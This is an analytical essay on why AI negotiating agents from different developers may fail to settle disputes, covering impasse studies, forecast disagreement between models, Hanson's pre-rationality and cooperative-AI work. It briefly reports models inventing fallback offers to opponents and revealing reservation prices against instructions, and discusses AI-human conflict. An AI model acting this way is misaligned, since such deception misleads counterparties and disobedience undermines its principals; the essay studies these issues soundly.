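Several studies have had language models negotiate with each other and counted how often they failed to reach a deal. In most of these studies, optimism about what happens without a deal can have little effect, because the prompt tells each agent what the outcomes are worth to it. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), for example, gives every agent a private value for each possible outcome. Neither agent has to predict a verdict, although neither knows the other's values.

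Many of these talks still fail. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026), a study of agents that exchange messages on behalf of different organisations, counted impasses in talks where a contract zone existed. Under one condition, 102 of 241 talks (42 per cent) ended in impasse, and under another, 161 of 231 (70 per cent) did. The inequality predicts none of these impasses. In one condition, a pair of small models reached the turn limit in 106 of 119 talks, which suggests that they were slow to find a deal but is little evidence of whether they disagreed about what would happen without one.

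In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), 330 of 1,080 trials ended without agreement. Pairs with an instruction to be fair generally agreed more often than pairs in which both agents were told to be aggressive. Conflict escalated in every trial that broke down, but in only 2.7 per cent of those that ended in agreement. The study does not claim that escalation caused the breakdowns, and it may be partly a symptom of them. Agreement was also rarer when traffic was equally dense on both sides, possibly because unequal traffic gives the agents an obvious argument for which side should yield.

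Capability seems to matter as well. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared models bargaining over supply contracts with a theoretical benchmark in which rational agents agree within two rounds whenever a deal benefits both. The talks involved private information, which also leads to trials in Bebchuk's model. More capable models realised more of the available gains and were better at avoiding contracts worse for them than no deal. If impasses in these tests come mainly from poor search, they should become rarer as models improve. Impasses caused by optimism about a verdict may not, because a capable negotiator that expects to win in court is right, by its own estimate, to refuse a deal.

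A rejected offer is also different from a failed negotiation. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same trading games. The statistical agents earned the most, even though others frequently rejected their aggressive proposals. The language models tended to make conservative proposals, so an agent with its own interests does not always bargain hard.

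The closest evidence on beliefs about the fallback is what negotiators told each other. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) had models and people negotiate over a price, and counted how often they told an opponent about a fallback they did not have. OpenAI's o4-mini did so 7 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1-nano 5 per cent and people 3 per cent. The negotiators' own prompts contradicted these claims. Some of the models also revealed their reservation prices early, against their instructions, which would tend to make a deal easier to find.

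### What nobody has tested

No published experiment seems to have tested models on the accident case or an equivalent, in which two agents read the same ambiguous file, predict the verdict from opposite sides and then try to settle. The debate experiments recorded forecasts but did not let the agents settle, while the negotiation studies recorded impasses without giving the agents an uncertain fallback to be optimistic about. So there is no direct evidence that a model's optimism about its side has caused an impasse.

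Existing tests for self-serving bias can measure a different tendency from expecting a judge to agree with one's side. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), for example, has a test in which a model is told that it succeeded or failed at a task and asked how far its own qualities explain the result. This tests whether the model takes credit for success.

*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) comes close to testing whether the model disputants who reject a settlement are the ones who expect more from a judge. The disputants read the background of a case, communicate through a mediator, and are then asked whether they accept the final proposal and to give a brief reason. They are not asked what a court would award if they refused. Asking this before and after the mediation would complete the test.

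Models would also allow a cleaner design than the accident case, in which nobody forecast the award both with a side and without one. An experimenter could ask one model to forecast the award as the plaintiff, as the defendant and as an observer, in separate sessions with the same file. The difference between the plaintiff's forecast and the observer's would be the effect of the side alone, once repeated runs had averaged out random variation.

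## Why differently trained AI agents might disagree about the fallback

Two copies of one model start with the same probabilities for a verdict, but agents from two developers may disagree about the verdict even before anyone assigns them a side.

### From training to impasse

Suppose the supplier and the customer in the 100,000-dollar lawsuit each send an AI agent to negotiate, and the agents come from different developers. Both agents read the same file. Each agent's estimate of the supplier's chance of winning depends on how often it expects such suppliers to win and which details it takes as signs of a strong case. It learned both in training, from text its developer selected and feedback its developer designed, and the two developers made different choices. So the supplier's agent may estimate the chance at 0.7 and the customer's agent may estimate it at 0.4, even if neither has misread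 the file.

Suppose the agents then exchange estimates, and each can verify that the other is sincere. Aumann's theorem would rule out a lasting disagreement only if they shared a prior, and they may not. The supplier's agent can therefore attribute the other agent's estimate of 0.4 to how that agent was trained and keep its own estimate, so the dispute goes to court.

Both agents may be serving their clients faithfully when this happens. For this reason, Stefan Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021) that aligning each AI system, or making it pursue the goals its users intend, would not be enough to prevent a catastrophic bargaining failure between several of them. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues classify the risks that appear, or become much harder to manage, when many AI systems interact. They think researchers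 have neglected these risks partly because making even a single system safe remains an unsolved problem.

The same reasoning could apply to an AI and a person. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses the bargaining model of war to argue that conflict between humans and AI systems is especially prone to information failures, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, people cannot easily interpret the systems, and AIs and humans analyse information differently. Only the last of these could leave the two sides disagreeing after both had seen all the evidence.

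### When conflict is cheap

AI could also lower the cost of a trial, which would let smaller disagreements block a deal. If automated lawyers cut the cost to 1,000 dollars a side, the total is 2 per cent of the stake. A supplier's agent that puts the supplier's chance of winning at 0.53 then wants at least 52,000 dollars, and a customer's agent that puts it at 0.50 will pay at most 51,000, so a gap of 0.03 is enough to prevent a deal. With the original costs, the same agents would have had a contract zone 17,000 dollars wide.

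But each failure also wastes less. Suppose the gap between two agents is normally distributed across disputes, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1.

| Total trial costs, share of stake | Disputes that go to trial | Average waste per dispute, share of stake |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 16% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 31% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 42% | 0.8% |

Cutting costs from 20 per cent to 2 per cent makes trials about twenty times as common, but total waste is greatest at a cost somewhere in between. Low-cost conflict is therefore most worrying where the parties do not bear all the costs. The inequality includes only the costs the two sides expect to bear themselves, so a court's time, or the harm a war does to a neutral neighbour, gives them no reason to settle.

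### How far apart the forecasts are

Forecasting contests provide the closest measurements of how much models from different developers disagree. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal et al., 2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, forecast each of the 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup before it was played. Each model gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win. For the same match under the same conditions, the correlation between two models' probabilities averaged 0.943.

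The study's results also allow a rough estimate of how much the models disagreed. Averaging the seven forecasts improved the error score by only 0.0047, and with this score the improvement equals the spread of the forecasts around their average. This implies that two models' probabilities for the same result typically differed by about 0.06. If the differences are normally distributed and models are assigned to sides at random, disagreement of this size would almost never block a deal when a trial costs 20 per cent of the stake, but would block more than a third of deals when it costs 2 per cent.

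Models' forecasts are probably more alike for football than they would be for a lawsuit. The strength of national teams is public and much discussed, and a model can use that record even without searching the web. The forecasts were about as similar without web search as with it. A model would have much less information for predicting how a particular judge would rule on an unusual contract dispute.

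Models can also disagree when they have the same evidence. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gave models the same news reports and betting prices for each event and scored their forecasts by average squared distance from what happened. On one set of 816 events, GPT-5 scored 0.179 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout 0.230. The square roots of two such scores cannot differ by more than the typical distance between the forecasts, so these two models' forecasts must have typically differed by more than 0.05, and possibly by much more.

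*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. If that extends to forecasts, differences in training may cause less disagreement about the fallback as models improve.

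Correlated forecasting errors are less informative. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. But an error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so errors can correlate even when forecasts don't. If two forecasters picked unrelated numbers averaging 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors would correlate at about 0.86 on questions that come out "yes" half the time. The average forecasts are more informative. All three models, which are now old, overestimated the chance of "yes", Claude by 0.07 and Gemini by 0.14, so Gemini's average forecast was 0.07 higher than Claude's on the same questions.

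Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, also found that models' errors were more alike on events after their training ended, when they could not be recalling the answer. Most of that increase in similarity came from four Claude models, which share a developer, so it is weak evidence about agents from different developers.

Two studies indicate that agents in a dispute could differ more than these averages suggest. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) reports that the strongest off-the-shelf models make tightly correlated forecasts, but that the forecasts of Grok 4 and of a model given extra training in forecasting differ more from the rest. A company that trains its own negotiator may likewise make its forecasts differ from those of other models. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored the same company calls with investors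 differently. Calls that divided the models did not go on to divide investors or analysts, so much of the disagreement probably came from the models and not from ambiguity in the calls. This looks more like a difference in priors than in evidence.

### Training, side and selection

An experimenter could separate the effect of training from the effect of the assigned side by testing each model on both sides of the case.

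| | Forecast as the supplier's agent | Forecast as the customer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Model B | 0.55 | 0.40 |

If the supplier uses model A and the customer uses model B, their ratings of the supplier's case differ by 0.30. Half of this gap comes from the side each model represents, since each rates the supplier's case 0.15 higher when it works for the supplier. The other half comes from differences in training. If both parties used A, the gap would shrink to 0.15, which would permit a settlement when a trial costs 20 per cent of the stake but not when it costs 2 per cent.

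If the parties swapped models, both agents would give the same estimate, 0.55. A difference in training can therefore help a settlement as easily as hinder it if chance decides who uses which model. Assigning each agent a side, by contrast, pushes their estimates apart every time, and in Prasad and Nguyen's debates it did so even between copies of one model.

Clients may not choose their agents at random, though. A supplier who tries several agents and hires the one that rates the supplier's case most highly will tend to hire A, and a customer who does the same will tend to hire B.

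Training could produce the same result without any shopping around. Suppose a developer has an agent negotiate thousands of simulated lawsuits and rewards it for the money it wins. As in Bar-Gill's model, a plaintiff that somewhat overrates its chances gets better settlements from a realistic opponent. The reward depends only on the settlement, so training would reinforce a false belief as readily as a deliberate bluff. But an agent that believes its inflated estimate, unlike one that is bluffing, would reject a poor offer even at the last minute.

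Failed talks also cost money in training, which should keep optimism from growing so large that it prevents deals, as in Bar-Gill's model. But an agent may carry that optimism into disputes it wasn't trained on. If a trial cost 20 per cent of the stake in training, a gap of 0.2 between the parties' forecasts would still have allowed a deal. Where a trial costs 2 per cent, the same gap is ten times the largest that allows one.

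The idea that rewarding an agent for bargaining well could give it false beliefs is a conjecture based on an analogy with human litigants. A developer may also train the agent to forecast accurately, and an agent can bargain hard while knowing what its case is worth. The developer could test for the effect by privately asking the agent to forecast real verdicts before and after negotiation training. If the forecasts shift towards whichever side the agent represents, the training has changed its beliefs as well as its tactics.

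### Whether an agent should trust its own prior

An AI agent may know, at least in outline, that its estimate of 0.7 came from a particular training run. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, asks what rational agents should conclude from such knowledge.

He begins with a pair of siblings. If there were genes for optimism and pessimism, you might have inherited the optimism gene from your mother while your sister inherited the pessimism gene from your father. Each of you had the same chance of getting either gene, and the draw had nothing to do with whether optimism is warranted. It seems irrational to be more hopeful than your sister about some event just because of that draw.

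To make this precise, Hanson imagines an earlier version of each agent that does not yet know which priors the agents will get. This earlier self has its own probabilities, which he calls a pre-prior. He requires the two to fit together, a condition he calls pre-rationality. Write q for agent 1's pre-prior, p₁ and p₂ for the priors that the two agents receive, and E for an event such as a win for the supplier. Then

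q(E | p₁, p₂) = p₁(E)

The agent's beliefs should match what its earlier self would have believed if it had learned which priors everyone had received. This condition also holds when both sides take account of any background information, such as the case file.

The supplier's agent has a prior that gives the supplier a 0.7 chance, while the other agent's prior gives 0.4. By the condition, the earlier self of the supplier's agent would put the chance at 0.7 on learning that the priors had come out this way, and at 0.4 on learning that they had been swapped. But if the supplier's agent believes that a swap would have had nothing to do with the merits of the case, the chance must be the same either way, so the agent can't hold all of these beliefs at once.

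So the agent can keep its 0.7 only if it thinks its own training would have produced a lower figure if the supplier's case had been weaker. It must also think that the other agent's training tracked the truth less well, in that any variation in the other's prior that is unrelated to its own prior is not evidence about the case. If both agents keep their estimates, each must think its own training tracked the truth better, so they must disagree about how their priors arose. This is the origin dispute in Hanson's title. Agents who agree enough about the origins must have the same prior, although the argument does not determine what it should be.

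For AI agents, some origins of a disagreement are easy to judge once known. Part of a model's training depends on random numbers unrelated to courts, so a difference due to them alone gives neither agent a reason to favor its own estimate, as with the siblings' genes. If a developer trained an agent to be confident so that it would bargain harder, the agent is like someone who learns that an experimenter adjusted their brain to make them think that fleas sing, an example Hanson takes from William Talbott. But if one developer included 5,000 of this judge's rulings in the training text, its agent has evidence that the other lacks. Hanson would count that as a difference in information, and the less informed agent should defer. In practice, evidence is hard to tell apart from these other influences, because training puts them all into the same network and the agent may be unable to say which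 produced its estimate.

The agents could test a dispute about origins by comparing track records. If one model predicts that suppliers win 70 per cent of such cases and the other predicts 40, about a dozen verdicts should show which is closer. Separating 53 per cent from 50 with the same confidence takes about 1,100 verdicts. Small gaps, which matter when conflict costs little, therefore take the longest to settle with evidence.

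*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a blog post on Hanson's paper, calls his condition "not clearly right" but grants that it would strongly support a common prior if it were right. The earlier self never existed, so one can ask why its imagined beliefs should bind the real agent. Gul raised a similar question about common priors. Hanson's condition only rules out combining a belief with an account of its origins that undermines it, so an agent need not discard every belief that has an accidental origin. A critic could say that all beliefs have such origins, and that discarding them all would leave the agent nothing to reason with, but this objection applies to a stronger requirement than Hanson's.

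Morris (1995) asked why economists accept that people's tastes are personal but not their probabilities. One answer is that a forecast can be well or badly founded, so an accidental origin counts against it, while a taste makes no claim about the world. Even if Hanson is right about rational agents, developers may not build agents that reason this way, and a client who profits from an agent's stubbornness has little reason to want one that does.

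### One forecaster for both sides

Two AI agents can both consult the same neutral model, an option people mostly lack. If both accept its estimate, the belief gap is zero and the contract zone is as wide as the cost of a trial. An inaccurate estimate still avoids the trial, though the error will make the settlement worse for one side. Models that make the same errors are therefore better for parties who want to settle, even though they are worse for averaging forecasts.

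Optimists should be willing to promise in advance to settle at the forecaster's estimate, for the same reason they would bet on a test case. Each agent expects a good forecaster's estimate to agree with its own, and neither has to pay for a trial. As with the bet, they have to commit before they learn the result. If they could run the forecaster on the file beforehand, the agent it disfavoured would refuse to sign. An agent that knows its estimate is unusual among models may also refuse, because it will expect any neutral model's estimate to favour its opponent.

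Firms could avoid these problems by promising to use one forecaster before there is a dispute, when neither knows which side it will be on. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research agenda for preventing conflict between AI systems powerful enough to transform society. One of the problems it covers is how agents can agree on a shared model of the game they are playing, and a promise to use one forecaster would be a simple case of this. Such a promise would be hard to enforce between states because they could not take a broken promise to court.

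Without a promise, a neutral forecast may still help a little, as it did for the dismissed workers in Mexico City.

Software agents might also let each other inspect their instructions, training records or networks. This could prove that an estimate of 0.7 is sincere, which would help with bluffing and private information. It would not remove a difference in priors, although training records could help settle a dispute about where those priors came from. Inspection is also risky for the agent that allows it. If the customer's agent can see that the supplier's agent would accept 45,000 dollars, it has no reason to offer more.

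### Disagreeing about fairness

Independently trained agents can also fail to agree when neither is uncertain about anything. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) show this in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* with a game in which two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

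An agent that wants the largest total will play B, which gives a total of 5 rather than 4. An agent that wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible will play S. Each principle is reasonable and treats the players impartially, but when an agent trained on one meets an agent trained on the other, they may keep choosing differently and get nothing in every round. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

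They trained small learning agents on this game, on a more complex one in which players collect coins on a grid, and on two standard games that each have one obvious way to cooperate. In the standard games, separately trained agents usually cooperated when they met. In the two bargaining games, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if they followed the same principle, and much worse if they followed different ones.

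The agents already knew every payoff, including the zero for failing to coordinate, so a shared forecast would not have helped. It did help to give some agents a set of acceptable principles and a rule for switching when the other player seemed to be following a different one. Coordination then failed only when the two agents' sets had no principle in common.

But flexible agents are easy to exploit. When an agent that accepts either principle meets one that accepts only one, they will always end up following the second agent's principle. Flexibility about priors would probably have the same drawback. If the supplier's agent will bargain from any estimate that a reasonable model might hold, the customer's agent does best to insist on 0.4, and they settle somewhere between 30,000 and 50,000 dollars. If the supplier's agent had instead insisted on 0.7 and the customer's agent had given way,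 the range would have been 60,000 to 80,000. Each developer therefore has a reason to build a stubborn agent, but if both do, the case goes to trial.

Stastny and colleagues leave disagreement over beliefs and models of the world to future work as a separate problem. An agent that could face either problem would need to know which one it had. If two agents accept the same forecast and still cannot settle, a better forecaster will not help them, and they need a rule for dividing what a settlement saves. In the lawsuit, that saving is only 2,000 dollars when a trial costs 2 per cent of the stake, so a disagreement about how to divide it matters little unless an agent would rather go to court than accept a split it considers unfair.
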